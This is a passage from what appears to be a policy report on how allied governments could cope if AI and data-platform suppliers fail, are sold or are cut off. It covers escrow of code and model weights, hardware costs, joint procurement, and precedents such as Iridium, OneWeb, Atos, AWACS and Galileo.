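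Separate systems also fail at the links between them. Ten national systems that exchange data directly need up to 45 links, one for each pair. An update at either end can break a link or drop a restriction such as "not for targeting". A common platform removes most of these links. Common standards would also reduce these failures, and they are part of the case for designs with several suppliers.

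The worse a joint failure would be, the safer a shared system has to be than separate ones. If one ally's outage counts as 1 unit of harm, ten separate systems that each fail in 2% of years cause an average of 0.2 units a year. If better security cuts a shared system's failure rate to 0.5%, the shared system does less harm on average unless an outage across all ten allies is more than 40 times as bad as an outage in one. A joint outage surely isn't that bad for planning training courses or ordering spare parts, but it might be for air defence on the first night of a war.

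Nobody has published failure rates for Maven or the national systems it might replace, so ministers cannot yet make this comparison with real figures. Average failure rates also describe accidents better than attacks. An enemy that can disable a shared platform will wait until the allies need it, and it will spend more on breaking into one system used by ten armies than on any of ten separate systems. A government that cuts off its allies' access can also choose when to do so.

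An ally can keep most of the benefits of a common platform and still limit the worst case with a fallback that shares none of its software. The fallback can be much cruder, as long as staff practise with it, but it would have to last for a while. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within 78 minutes, but ten days passed before it reported that the number of Windows computers running its software was back to about 99% of the level before the update.

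## If the company fails: rescue, escrow and running the software alone

An ally that falls back on cruder tools after a fault expects the supplier to fix the fault. If the supplier has gone out of business, the ally has to find someone to rescue the company or keep running the software alone.

### How supply can end without a quarrel

An insolvent company rarely closes immediately. In the United States it usually files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which holds off creditors while the managers reorganise the business or sell it. The managers can abandon contracts with the court's approval. Since 1988, section 365(n) of the code has let a customer that licensed software keep using it after the supplier abandons the contract, provided the customer keeps paying. But the supplier no longer has to repair or update the software. A ministry that sends questions to a model on the developer's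 servers may not hold a licence of this kind, and its service will stop when the developer can't pay for the computers.

A healthy company can also be sold to an owner its customers would not have chosen. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can review the sale of a foreign company that supplies customers in Britain, but they would struggle to undo one American firm's purchase of another. The founders of the two main suppliers, Palantir and Anthropic, could probably block an unwelcome buyer. Palantir's three founders control just under half of its votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. In Chapter 11 bankruptcy, however, a judge can approve a sale of the company's assets without a shareholder vote, so these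 arrangements are weakest when the company is failing.

Companies also retire products that still work. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows XP in April 2014, more than twelve years after its release. A year later the US Navy still had about 100,000 workstations running XP or other outdated Microsoft products, and it agreed to pay the company $9.1m for further security fixes. AI developers often retire a model within two or three years. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't extend beyond the company's life, when a ministry would need the weights most.

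The staff can leave even if the company survives. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 people at another developer, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid about $650m, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection kept its name and its shareholders, so a change-of-ownership clause in their contracts would not have helped its customers.

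### Which suppliers could run out of money

Palantir shows no sign of failing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.3bn, 96% more than a year earlier, and it expects about $8.53bn for the whole year (Gerut, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026). Its profit for the quarter was $1.128bn, nearly half of its revenue (dpa-AFX, *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises*, 2026).

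Allies have more reason to worry that Palantir will neglect them than that it will fail. For the first time, it earned more from American companies ($984m) than from the US government ($953m). Customers outside the United States provided only about a sixth of its revenue. If good engineers are scarce, Palantir has commercial reasons to assign them to an American bank before a European army.

Anthropic's position is harder to judge. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3bn and its operations generated $3.93bn in cash, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It reported an $80bn loss for the same period, but most of this came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares, which used no cash. It held $122bn in cash and short-term investments. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81.3bn according to *Anthropic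 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), but more than $100bn according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth $630bn, and it cannot cancel about 70% of that, or roughly $441bn. This is more than twice its mid-year cash and the CBS figure for the share sale combined. The rest has to come from future sales or new capital. Anthropic's sales have been growing extremely fast, but it made an operating loss of $567m in the latest quarter.

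OpenAI relies far more on investors' patience. It expects to spend $45bn more than it takes in this year, about 80% above its earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and a further $40bn in 2027. Last quarter it made an operating loss of $13.5bn on revenue of $10bn. It has been struggling to raise $20bn, which would last six months at next year's rate. The major agencies have not given it a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive, as Dina noted. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to about $105bn next year, and if it is right, investors will probably keep paying. NATO's cyber defenders use its models heavily, so they have an interest in OpenAI meeting that forecast.

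Woodward and Rogoyski call the leading developers "commercially fragile", but they think another company would probably buy one that failed, and that running costs and the pace of development would then change. This seems right. By the time customers use a model, its developer has already spent the money to train it, so a buyer will keep it running as long as customers pay more than the computers and staff cost. But the buyer may see no reason to spend billions on the next model. An army whose supplier goes bankrupt is therefore more likely to end up with an ageing model than with none.

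### Iridium, OneWeb and Atos

Governments have rescued failing suppliers of military technology before. Iridium, a company backed by Motorola, spent about $5bn on 66 satellites that could connect phone calls from anywhere on Earth. It began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999 because it had far too few customers to pay its debts. Civilian users lost their service in March 2000, and Motorola prepared to steer the satellites into the atmosphere to burn up.

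The Pentagon had built its own ground station for Iridium in Hawaii and wanted to keep the system. In December 2000 it agreed to pay $72m for two years of unlimited calls by 20,000 government users, or $150 per user per month. Options could take the total to $252m by 2007. With that income assured, a new company bought the whole system for $25m, 0.5% of what it had cost. The US government accepted part of the liability for damage from falling satellites and gained the right to order them out of orbit in certain circumstances.

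Civilian service resumed in 2001, and the satellites lasted for nearly two decades. When they needed replacing, France's export-credit agency guaranteed most of a $1.8bn loan because the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space was building the new ones. Bankruptcy had made the original system cheap by wiping out the debts, but it did not pay for a successor. An AI model would need a similarly expensive replacement within about a year.

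In 2020 the British government helped buy OneWeb, a London satellite internet company, out of bankruptcy. OneWeb had launched 74 of a planned 648 satellites when its main investor, SoftBank, declined to provide more money, and it filed for bankruptcy in March. The government and the Indian group Bharti won the auction in July with $500m each and completed the purchase in November. The most senior civil servant at the business department had asked her minister for a written order because Britain might lose its entire investment. The government kept the final say over any future sale of OneWeb and, on national security grounds, over other countries' access to its technology.

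OneWeb then needed more than a billion dollars from other investors to finish the network. In March 2022, after Britain imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's space agency refused to launch 36 OneWeb satellites unless Britain sold its stake. OneWeb wrote off the satellites and turned to American and Indian rockets for its remaining launches. It merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2023. Eutelsat's shares lost most of their value over the next year and a half, and in 2025 Britain agreed to invest another €163m. The same fundraising made France the largest shareholder, with nearly 30%, five years after Britain rescued the network.

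France chose to rescue only part of the computer-services group Atos. The group had debts of €5bn, according to left-wing deputies who proposed an amendment in the French National Assembly. AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026) reported that the state bought the business now called Bull, which builds supercomputers for nuclear weapons development. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and relies on simulations instead. A French Senate report on Atos called the group's high-performance computing an essential link in the deterrent.

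The state made a first offer in November 2024. On 2 June 2025 Atos (2025) announced a firmer offer of €410m, of which €110m depended on the business's later results. The two sides signed in July and completed the sale on 31 March 2026 for up to €404m, according to Atos (2026). The price fell slightly because the sale no longer included a data consultancy. Bull, which has more than 3,000 staff and had revenue of about €720m in 2025, describes its new owner as a long-term shareholder that will preserve critical expertise.

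The deputies wanted the state to take over the whole group because they thought all of it mattered to defence and daily life. Buying one division was cheaper, and feasible because supercomputers are a distinct business with their own engineers. Palantir's defence work would be harder to separate because the company's military and commercial customers use much of the same code.

The Atos case also shows that buying from a domestic supplier does not protect an army from that supplier's insolvency. French ministers could act because the company, its engineers and most of the relevant law were French, but the purchase still took sixteen months to complete after their first offer. Iridium's rescue also took sixteen months from its bankruptcy filing, and OneWeb's took eight. An ally should therefore plan to manage for about a year before a new owner takes charge.

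### Who would rescue a supplier that many allies share?

Suppose that keeping a failed supplier going for a year costs £300m, and that ten allies each value that year at £50m. Together they would gain £500m, so a rescue is worth paying for. But no ally would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to contribute. If the United States valued the same year at £400m, it would pay the whole bill, and the ten allies would have little reason to offer anything. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out this logic in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They argued that the largest member of an alliance tends to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of protecting all its members.

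This partly helps allies that use American software, since they might benefit from a rescue without paying for it. But the government that pays also sets the terms. The Pentagon's deal with Iridium specified airtime for American government users. A similar deal for a data platform might pay for monthly security updates and the applications American commands use, but leave the links to a Danish logistics database unmaintained. OneWeb's British owners likewise took power over other countries' access.

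The Defense Production Act lets the Pentagon put its own orders ahead of a company's other work. Allies that have security-of-supply arrangements with the Pentagon, including Britain, Italy and Norway, can ask for the same priority, but American officials decide whether to grant it. If the Pentagon and an ally both need the last few engineers who understand a failing product, the ally depends on the Pentagon to spare them.

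Allied governments could try to buy the supplier, but they would need Washington's consent because the US president can block a foreign purchase of an American company on security grounds. They would also need a great deal of money. France paid less than half a billion euros for Bull, but Anthropic's non-cancellable computing contracts are worth about five times Britain's annual defence spending. A bankruptcy court could free a buyer from many of those contracts, but the buyer would still have to pay for computers to run the models. For most allies, it is more realistic to secure the means to run the software they already have.

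### How escrow works

In an escrow arrangement, a supplier deposits software or documents with a third party, called an escrow agent, who hands them to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's failure. The deposit has to contain everything a competent outsider would need to run the software without the supplier.

| Part of the deposit | Data platform | AI model |
|---|---|---|
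| The product | Source code, the instructions programmers write | Weights |
| Tools to make it run | Compilers, code libraries and installation scripts | The program that runs the weights, and the one that divides text into tokens |
| Keys | Keys that unlock the code, approve updates and extend licences | Key to the encrypted weights |
| Documents | Design notes, known faults and evidence for security accreditation | Test results, known refusals and safety settings |
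| Means of improving it | The same source code, with its automated tests | Training data, training programs and large amounts of computing power |

Licence keys and account access are easy to overlook. A program that checks for a valid licence may not start once the licence expires, even if the customer has all its code. For software that runs in a rented cloud, the customer also needs the account passwords and the right to take over the payments. Otherwise the cloud company may delete the system before a dispute over its ownership is settled.

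The agent should test the deposit before anyone needs it. The simplest test checks that the files are present and readable. A better one builds the program from the deposit on a clean computer and compares it with the version in use. In the best test, engineers who have never worked for the supplier try to repair a deliberately planted fault using only the deposit. Escrow agents have long warned that many deposits are incomplete. They have an interest in saying so because they sell the tests, but the warning is plausible, since suppliers have little reason to maintain a deposit they hope nobody will open. The deposit also has to be updated as the product changes. If the supplier releases updates monthly, as Palantir does, a deposit made once a year could be eleven versions old.

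The contract then has to define the events that release the deposit. Bankruptcy is an unreliable trigger because American courts often refuse to enforce terms that penalise a company merely for filing. A failure to provide support for fourteen days is easier to prove, and it also covers a supplier that has abandoned the product without announcing it. The loss of a specified number of engineers would cover a case like Inflection's, which a clause about shareholders would miss.

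To have the deposit released, the customer typically writes to the escrow agent, who informs the supplier. The supplier has perhaps ten working days to object, and if it does, an arbitrator decides. An army in the middle of an operation can't wait that long. Its contract could instead require the agent to release the deposit at once, with the arbitrator awarding damages later if the customer was wrong. Suppliers will resist such a clause because they can't make a secret confidential again once it has been disclosed.

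When source code is released from escrow, the customer normally receives a right to maintain the product for its own use, but not to own or sell it. A ministry with few programmers also needs the right to show the code to contractors, and to hire the supplier's former engineers despite their confidentiality agreements. Allies on a shared platform need the right to share repairs with each other. If Danish engineers repaired a fault in their copy, they would want to send the repair to Poland, but ten separately negotiated licences might forbid it. The exit plan in Britain's 2022 contract with Palantir is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it provides for an escrow deposit.

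### Why a model is harder to take over

Escrow suits ordinary software because people can read source code. If a platform lists a lorry as available while it is under repair, an engineer can search the code for the faulty rule, correct it and test the result. Learning a large program well enough to do this safely may take months, but the code contains the information the engineer needs.

An engineer cannot search a model's weights for the number that makes it misread a Polish place name. The ministry could train the model further on a few thousand corrected examples. This costs far less than training from the beginning, but it can damage abilities that worked before, so the ministry would have to test the whole model again. To produce a successor, the ministry would need the developer's data and training methods, and computing power that few states could afford.

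In another respect, a model is easier to take over than a platform, because engineers have far fewer connections to an army's databases to maintain. The program that runs a model is also smaller, and free programs of this kind already run many large models. A small team could keep an unchanged model answering questions for years if it had the hardware.

### The hardware and its cost

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and on how precisely the computer stores each one. With N parameters at b bits each, the weights occupy

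N × b / 8 bytes

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Models run on specialised chips called accelerators. A large accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, so it takes eight to hold the weights alone.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Accelerators needed, at 192 gigabytes each |
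|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 30 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 15 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 8 |

Storing a model's weights less precisely lets it run on much less hardware, but it can make answers worse, especially if the developer did not train the model to run at lower precision.

Eight accelerators have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 136 for the working memory the model uses to keep track of each document and conversation. If a long intelligence report took up 10 gigabytes, thirteen officers could work on such reports at once, and a fourteenth would have to wait. The software that runs the model also needs some of this memory, so eight accelerators are the bare minimum.

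Suppose a server with eight accelerators costs $500,000 and lasts four years. A ministry that keeps two servers at each of two sites, so that it can test changes and survive a fire, then spends $500,000 a year on hardware. If each server draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $70,000 a year. Ten engineers at $200,000 each, including overheads, cost another $2m. On these assumptions the total is about $2.6m a year, more than three-quarters of it for people. That is far less than the £80m a year that Britain pays for Palantir's software, but it covers only the running of one unchanging model.

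Heavy use would require much more hardware. NATO's peak of 300 billion tokens a month for cyber defence averages about 116,000 a second. If one server could handle 5,000 tokens a second, NATO would need 24 servers even if the work arrived evenly through the day and night, and many more to cope with an attack. A ministry can afford to prepare to run a planning assistant without the supplier, but replacing a large cyber defence service would mean keeping a small data centre ready for an emergency that might never come, or taking the hardware from other work.

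Kimi K3 is a convenient example because its developer publishes its size and an ally can download it without escrow. The developers of Claude and GPT generally keep the size of their models secret. A ministry negotiating a deposit of weights should therefore ask what hardware the model needs, and test the model on that hardware before relying on the deposit.

### Ageing, theft and export licences

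A copy of the software released from escrow starts to go out of date immediately. If a rescue takes sixteen months, as Iridium's did, a platform with monthly updates will miss sixteen updates. The ministry's engineers would have to find and fix security flaws that the supplier used to handle for every customer, though they could leave some unfixed on a network cut off from the internet. A ministry would have much less time to benefit from inherited AI software than from the right to the F-35's technical data, which would help mechanics for decades.

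Every deposit also gives thieves another target. Weights of 1.4 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in under twenty minutes. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief with suitable hardware can use the weights immediately and can train away the model's refusals. A developer whose market value rests largely on its models therefore has good reason to refuse a deposit, or to charge heavily for one.

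Encryption can make it safer to deposit the model's weights. The supplier could place encrypted weights on the ministry's own servers and divide the key among five holders, such as the supplier, the ministry, a court and two escrow agents, so that any three could unlock the model together. One dishonest holder could not steal the model, and the ministry would not have to move a huge file during an emergency. However, the ministry could test the deposit only by unlocking it, so the holders would have to meet for rehearsals.

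The ministry may also need the US government's permission to receive the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with easier terms for eighteen close allies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, but the law behind it remains, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. Keeping the deposit in Europe would not remove this risk. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so a similarly worded order could prohibit an escrow agent in Brussels from handing weights to a ministry in the same city.

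Bankruptcy makes an export licence harder to get, because the American exporter normally applies for it and a company in liquidation may have no staff left to do so. An ally would do better to have the supplier apply when they sign the contract, and to have the licence cover both the deposit and the later release. The Commerce Department could still revoke the licence, but the ministry would not have to wait for a new one while the supplier's engineers were leaving.

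## Buying together

In joint procurement, governments negotiate and sign as one buyer. The main argument for it is that several ministries asking together might be harder to refuse than one. Palantir or Anthropic could easily do without a single ministry's business, so either could turn down that ministry's request for an escrow deposit.

People use "buying together" to mean three things. Allies can buy one product together, as NATO did with Maven, but this can deepen their dependence on the supplier. They can negotiate together for guarantees of continued access to products they buy separately, which can make the dependence safer. They can also build an alternative together that none of them could afford alone, which can end the dependence.

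### What a joint order changes

Allies that negotiate as one team can compare their contracts, as the supplier already can, and ask for the best terms any of them has obtained. They can also share the cost of testing. Suppose ten ministries each spend £2m checking the same model for errors and refusals. For £5m, a joint team could run a more thorough trial than any single ministry's, leaving each ministry to test only its own language, data and secret tasks.

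A joint team should also find it easier to get good exit terms, such as a year's notice or a tested way to export applications, because much of the supplier's work in providing them is the same for ten customers as for one.

A larger order does less for the price than one might expect. Let V be the most an ally would pay each year rather than turn to its best alternative, and k the least the supplier would accept rather than walk away. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the price is

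(V + k) / 2

Suppose an ally would pay up to £80m and the supplier would accept as little as £20m, its cost of serving one more army. If they split the difference, the ally pays £50m. Ten such allies negotiating together would pay up to £800m, and the supplier would accept £200m, so splitting the difference gives £500m, or £50m each. Pooling their orders gains the allies nothing here because the supplier risks losing ten customers at once but the allies also risk losing ten platforms.

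| Situation | Most each ally would pay | Least the supplier would accept, per ally | Price per ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten allies negotiate separately | £80m | £20m | £50m |
| They negotiate together, and nothing else changes | £80m | £20m | £50m |
| A rival offers to build a platform for all ten | £50m | £20m | £35m |
| The supplier's engineers could also earn more elsewhere | £50m | £40m | £45m |

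A joint order lowers the price if it gives the allies a better alternative to the supplier. A rival might build a platform for ten armies that it would not build for one, and allies that switched together could still exchange data with each other. But the supplier may have better alternatives too. If its engineers could work for an American bank instead, it will count the profit lost on that work as a cost of serving the allies. If that raises its lowest acceptable price above £50m, the most the allies would pay, the supplier will give up all ten as customers.

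Joint bargaining can leave buyers worse off. In 1999 the economists Tasneem Chipty and Christopher Snyder estimated that merging weakened American cable television companies' bargaining position against channel owners. Each extra block of viewers was worth more to a channel than the one before, so a cable company negotiating alone could threaten to withhold the last and most valuable block. A shared military platform may work the same way, because each ally's data makes it more useful to the rest.

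### How much Palantir would miss Europe

At present, Palantir would lose little of its revenue if European armies stopped buying from it. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned about $370m from all customers outside the United States, including private companies. Its American revenue grew by 23%, or about $360m, from the previous quarter, according to the transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That increase alone was almost as large as its entire revenue abroad for the quarter. Grasso reported Karp as saying that the company keeps its European contracts only because its founders believe in its mission. He would have reason to tell a customer this even if it were false, but the revenue figures support his claim.

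A joint European buyer would still be one of Palantir's largest customers. If the €1.4bn of known European contracts run for five years on average, they bring in roughly $320m a year. That is more than twice the $146m that Palantir's twenty largest customers pay on average, but less than 4% of its expected revenue for 2026. Palantir's recent growth also may not last. Its total contract value rose only 6% in the year to the third quarter, far more slowly than its revenue, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026). Commercial customers may also take NATO's choice of Palantir as a recommendation, and may worry if ten governments leave together.

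For now, allies negotiating jointly with Palantir should probably use what influence they have to get better exit terms and a lower renewal price. Threatening to leave would probably achieve little until a rival is ready.

### NATO's jointly owned aircraft

NATO has owned a fleet of American aircraft since the 1980s. In December 1978 a group of allies agreed to buy 18 Boeing E-3A aircraft, usually called AWACS, whose rotating radar can track other aircraft hundreds of kilometres away. Boeing delivered them between 1982 and 1985. Multinational crews fly them from Geilenkirchen in Germany. All are registered in Luxembourg, which could never have bought such a fleet alone. After the September 2001 attacks, some of them patrolled American airspace for seven months.

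Britain initially chose to develop its own radar aircraft, a version of the Nimrod. It cancelled the project in 1986 after spending nearly £1bn and bought Boeing's aircraft instead. People who think the best available system is worth the dependence can fairly cite both the cancellation and the purchase.

NATO still depended on Boeing after buying the aircraft. In 2019 it signed a $1bn contract with the company to keep the remaining aircraft in service until 2035, and in 2023 it chose another Boeing aircraft, the E-7, to begin replacing them. A joint purchase that relies on its largest member for money can also collapse if that member withdraws. The United States left the E-7 programme in July 2025, and in November the other partners dropped their plan to buy six. The Dutch defence ministry said the purchase had lost its strategic and financial basis.

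The partners also depend on each other. In March 2011 Germany, which had declined to support the intervention in Libya, withdrew its crew members from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. An ally that disapproved of an operation could similarly withdraw its staff or its data from a shared platform.

With Maven, NATO again bought one American product for many users, this time without competition. Britain's defence ministry then cited compatibility with NATO as a reason for renewing its own Palantir contract. So the joint purchase made it harder for a single ally to choose another product, although it suited NATO's aim of getting a common picture quickly. A joint contract could avoid much of this problem if it fixed the renewal price in advance and gave the members the right to move their data and applications as a group. It is not publicly known whether the Maven contract does either.

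### The European Union's loans

The EU has tried to use joint buying to reduce its members' dependence on outsiders. Its largest scheme, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), lends member states up to €150bn, repayable over up to 45 years. Purchases must normally involve at least two countries, though SAFE also accepted contracts that a single state had signed by 30 May 2026. By April 2026 governments had approved loans for 18 states, according to the Council of the EU's *What is Security Action for Europe (SAFE)?*. Poland was the first to be paid and was allotted about €43bn, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches SAFE defence loans with Poland as first €43b recipient* (2026). Payments continue until the end of 2030, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, so it is too early to judge how the loans have affected military software.

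The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) is much smaller, at €1.5bn, and has similar rules on foreign components and design, according to the law firm CMS's *The 35% rule and design authority* (2026). EUbusiness reported that it also creates the EU's first common framework for keeping defence supplies moving in a crisis. The ARES Group (2025), a network of armaments researchers, notes that the EU has the same intense argument about non-EU companies every time it launches such a scheme.

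SAFE's answer is in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), which sets three main conditions:

- **Ownership.** Contractors must have their base and management in the EU, Ukraine or a few closely associated countries such as Norway, and no other country or foreign company may control them. A foreign-owned company based in the EU can qualify after official screening, or by guaranteeing that its owner will not stop it delivering and that no foreign state will see classified information.
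- **Content.** Components from outside those countries may make up at most 35% of the cost of all components.
- **Control over design.** For some products, including AI and command systems, the contractor must be free to change the design without foreign restrictions. This includes the legal right to replace or remove a restricted component.

These conditions would probably keep Palantir from selling a planning platform under SAFE. A European subsidiary could offer the guarantees, but most of its code would come from the United States, and US export law could restrict what the subsidiary did with it.

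The rules are weaker against a foreign model inside a European product. Suppose the components of a European company's platform cost €100m, including €20m for a licence to use an American language model. The model's share is 20%, so the platform easily passes the content test, even if it couldn't analyse anything without the model. A model that is free to download would add nothing to the foreign share, however much the platform relied on it. SAFE does bar components from countries that threaten the EU's security interests, which might exclude Chinese models.

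The ownership rule might not apply to the model's developer either. The regulation counts a company as a subcontractor only if it supplies something critical, needs access to classified information and receives at least 15% of the contract's value. In this example the developer receives 13%.

Control over design is the most useful condition for AI, because it requires the European company to have the right to remove the American model. The company would also need the practical ability to do so, and even the Pentagon, with every legal right and several willing suppliers, took seven months to replace Claude. The EU does not apply this condition to cyber defence, so the rules are looser for the kind of tool that Washington withdrew in June 2026 than for a planning platform. For general-purpose software that the law does not class as a defence product, governments need only set "appropriate"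 conditions of their own.

SAFE also makes it easier to buy without competition. It treats every purchase as urgent, so governments can negotiate with a company without publishing a tender, and other states can join an existing contract if the supplier agrees. This makes sense for artillery shells, which work much the same whoever makes them. But buying a data platform this way could lead Europe to repeat the Maven purchase, with one supplier chosen without competition and more customers joining each year.

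These conditions apply only to purchases made with SAFE loans. Poland, the first country to receive one, has also signed a contract for Maven.

Allies outside the EU have reason to worry about European content rules. Canadian companies have been able to take part more fully in SAFE since an agreement in June 2026, but talks on a similar deal with Britain broke down in November 2025 over how much Britain would pay. Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, argues that governments should stop treating sovereignty as one thing. They could decide separately how far to protect their data, operations, industry and freedom to choose suppliers. A ministry following this advice might insist on running its own servers but accept a foreign company's code. SAFE's design rule fits this approach better than its 35% cap, which mainly protects European industry.

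### Galileo

The EU's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is the best-known case of allies building an alternative to a service another ally already gave them. The American military ran GPS and let civilians use it for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal accurate only to about 100 metres. NATO forces could use the encrypted military signal. After the United States ended the deliberate errors, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski think this possibility was enough to make both allies and rivals build their own systems, because assurances of access are "never fully credible".

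The European Commission also wanted contracts for European companies and predicted that Galileo would create more than 100,000 jobs, so even a perfect American guarantee might not have stopped the project.

In 2000 the Commission expected Galileo to cost a little over €3bn and to begin service in 2008, with private companies paying a large share. The companies could not agree on terms, and in 2007 the EU took over the whole cost. The first services began in December 2016, eight years late. By then the cost was usually estimated at €10bn.

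Galileo works, and building an independent system did not split the alliance. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed on a common civilian signal, so one receiver can use both Galileo and GPS. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users did not notice because their receivers still had GPS. But Galileo was never fully independent. Europe lost access to Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine and its own new rocket was late, so in 2024 it launched four Galileo satellites with SpaceX.

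A pooled system can also exclude a former partner, as Britain found with Galileo. Galileo has an encrypted service for governments and armed forces, which is meant to keep working when others fail. Britain had paid about £1.2bn towards Galileo, and a British company had built the navigation equipment for many of the satellites. But EU rules, which Britain had helped write, barred non-members from developing the secure service and required them to have a special agreement to use it. In 2018 the Commission began shutting British companies out of the most sensitive work. The British government then said its forces would not use Galileo, because it could not rely on a system whose security it had no part in. It studied building its own system, estimated to cost £3–5bn, but gave up the plan in 2020. British forces still had the American military signal. The founding agreement of any shared AI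 system should therefore settle what a departing member may keep.

A European AI model that arrived eight years late would be useless because the best models change within months, whereas GPS changed slowly enough for Galileo to catch up. The EU plans four or five computing centres with about 100,000 AI processors each, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and it will have to import the processors. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000, more than all the planned centres together.

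Allies could still pool their efforts on a less advanced model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's best. That would be good enough for routine staff work, though perhaps not for cyber defence. A shared data platform is a better candidate for the Galileo approach, because platforms change more slowly and the hard part is connecting them to the allies' own systems. Sharing one would also keep countries from building separate "sovereign" systems that do not work together, a danger Bego (2026) describes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*.

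### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states, alone or in groups, negotiate standing assurances from the governments that control the best models. These would include published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends anyway. They also want developers to build systems that keep allied cyber agencies connected when other customers lose access.

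Published criteria would have made little difference to the June 2026 order, since any plausible list would include a serious security risk, which is what officials said they had found. A duty to consult would have given the British government a hearing before the order instead of a weekend of lobbying after it. But the US government would surely insist on an exception for emergencies, and would have used it in this case.

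An exemption agreed beforehand would have been much more useful. Lutnick's second letter showed that the government could exempt organisations by name, though it named only American ones. If a list of allied cyber agencies with verified accounts had already existed, Anthropic might have kept serving them from the first night. The right to run a copy on allied servers, or to buy a substitute on terms agreed earlier, would be a better remedy than money, which would not restore the missing tool.

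Allies have to decide what such a guarantee is worth. If a cutoff would cost a ministry £200m and a guarantee reduces the yearly chance of one from 5% to 2%, the guarantee is worth £6m a year. Washington may ask for concessions worth much more than that. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. A deal that also required allies to buy American computers and cloud services would make an AI cutoff less likely but leave them dependent on the United States for those products too.

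Negotiating together would stop Washington from playing allies off against each other, but a larger group is harder to trust with a dangerous model. The US export rule of January 2025, since cancelled, favoured eighteen allies, and Poland was not among them. The group most likely to get a strong guarantee may therefore exclude some of the countries nearest to Russia.

### What would make a promise credible

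In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The backup is the stronger promise, because a lawsuit keeps a service running only if a judge blocks the order quickly. When Anthropic received an order in June 2026, it obeyed before arguing against it, and a company facing heavy penalties will usually do the same.

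A promise from the US government is stronger, but officials can withdraw a licensing exemption. Canadian companies had long been able to import many American military goods without a licence. In 1999 the State Department sharply cut back this exemption because it believed that some of the goods were reaching hostile countries. The department restored much of the exemption in 2001, after Canada had tightened its controls. An exemption for Australia and Britain, in force since 2024, is more secure because Congress wrote it into law, but officials can still change the list of technologies it excludes.

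A promise is also more believable if whoever makes it would lose something by breaking it. Oliver Williamson compared this to an exchange of hostages, in which each side gives the other something it would hate to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies use their own strengths, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands could badly hurt the American AI industry by withholding these machines. But doing so would also hurt ASML and every ally that needs the chips, so Washington might doubt that the Dutch would do it over an eighteen-day interruption.

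A promise is most convincing when the country making it gives up the ability to break it. In 2007, when the EU was already committed to its own system, Galileo, the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the equipment for deliberately degrading the civilian signal. The equivalent for AI would be to let allies keep a working copy of the model on their own servers. Washington might accept this for a model that drafts plans and summarises reports, but is much less likely to for one that can find flaws in every major operating system, because a stolen copy could do so much harm. Allies are therefore least likely to get a firm guarantee for cyber defence, where an interruption would hurt them soonest.

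## Open standards, several suppliers and domestic replacements

An ally that can't get a firm promise from Washington can still prepare to replace a supplier. The usual method is a modular open systems approach, a design with published interfaces that lets a buyer replace one part without rebuilding the rest. This works only if another supplier makes a suitable replacement. Several European governments doubt that anyone yet makes a full substitute for Palantir's platform, and are funding weaker domestic alternatives.

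### The parts of a replaceable system

Wei and Shu propose that the state should own the layer that directs the work and treat each company's model as a removable component. They have not built or tested such a system. A version for a military data platform would have five parts.

| Part | What it does | What the ministry needs to own |
|---|---|---|
| Data format and ontology | Sets the form of each record and what it stands for | The master definitions, stored outside any supplier's platform |
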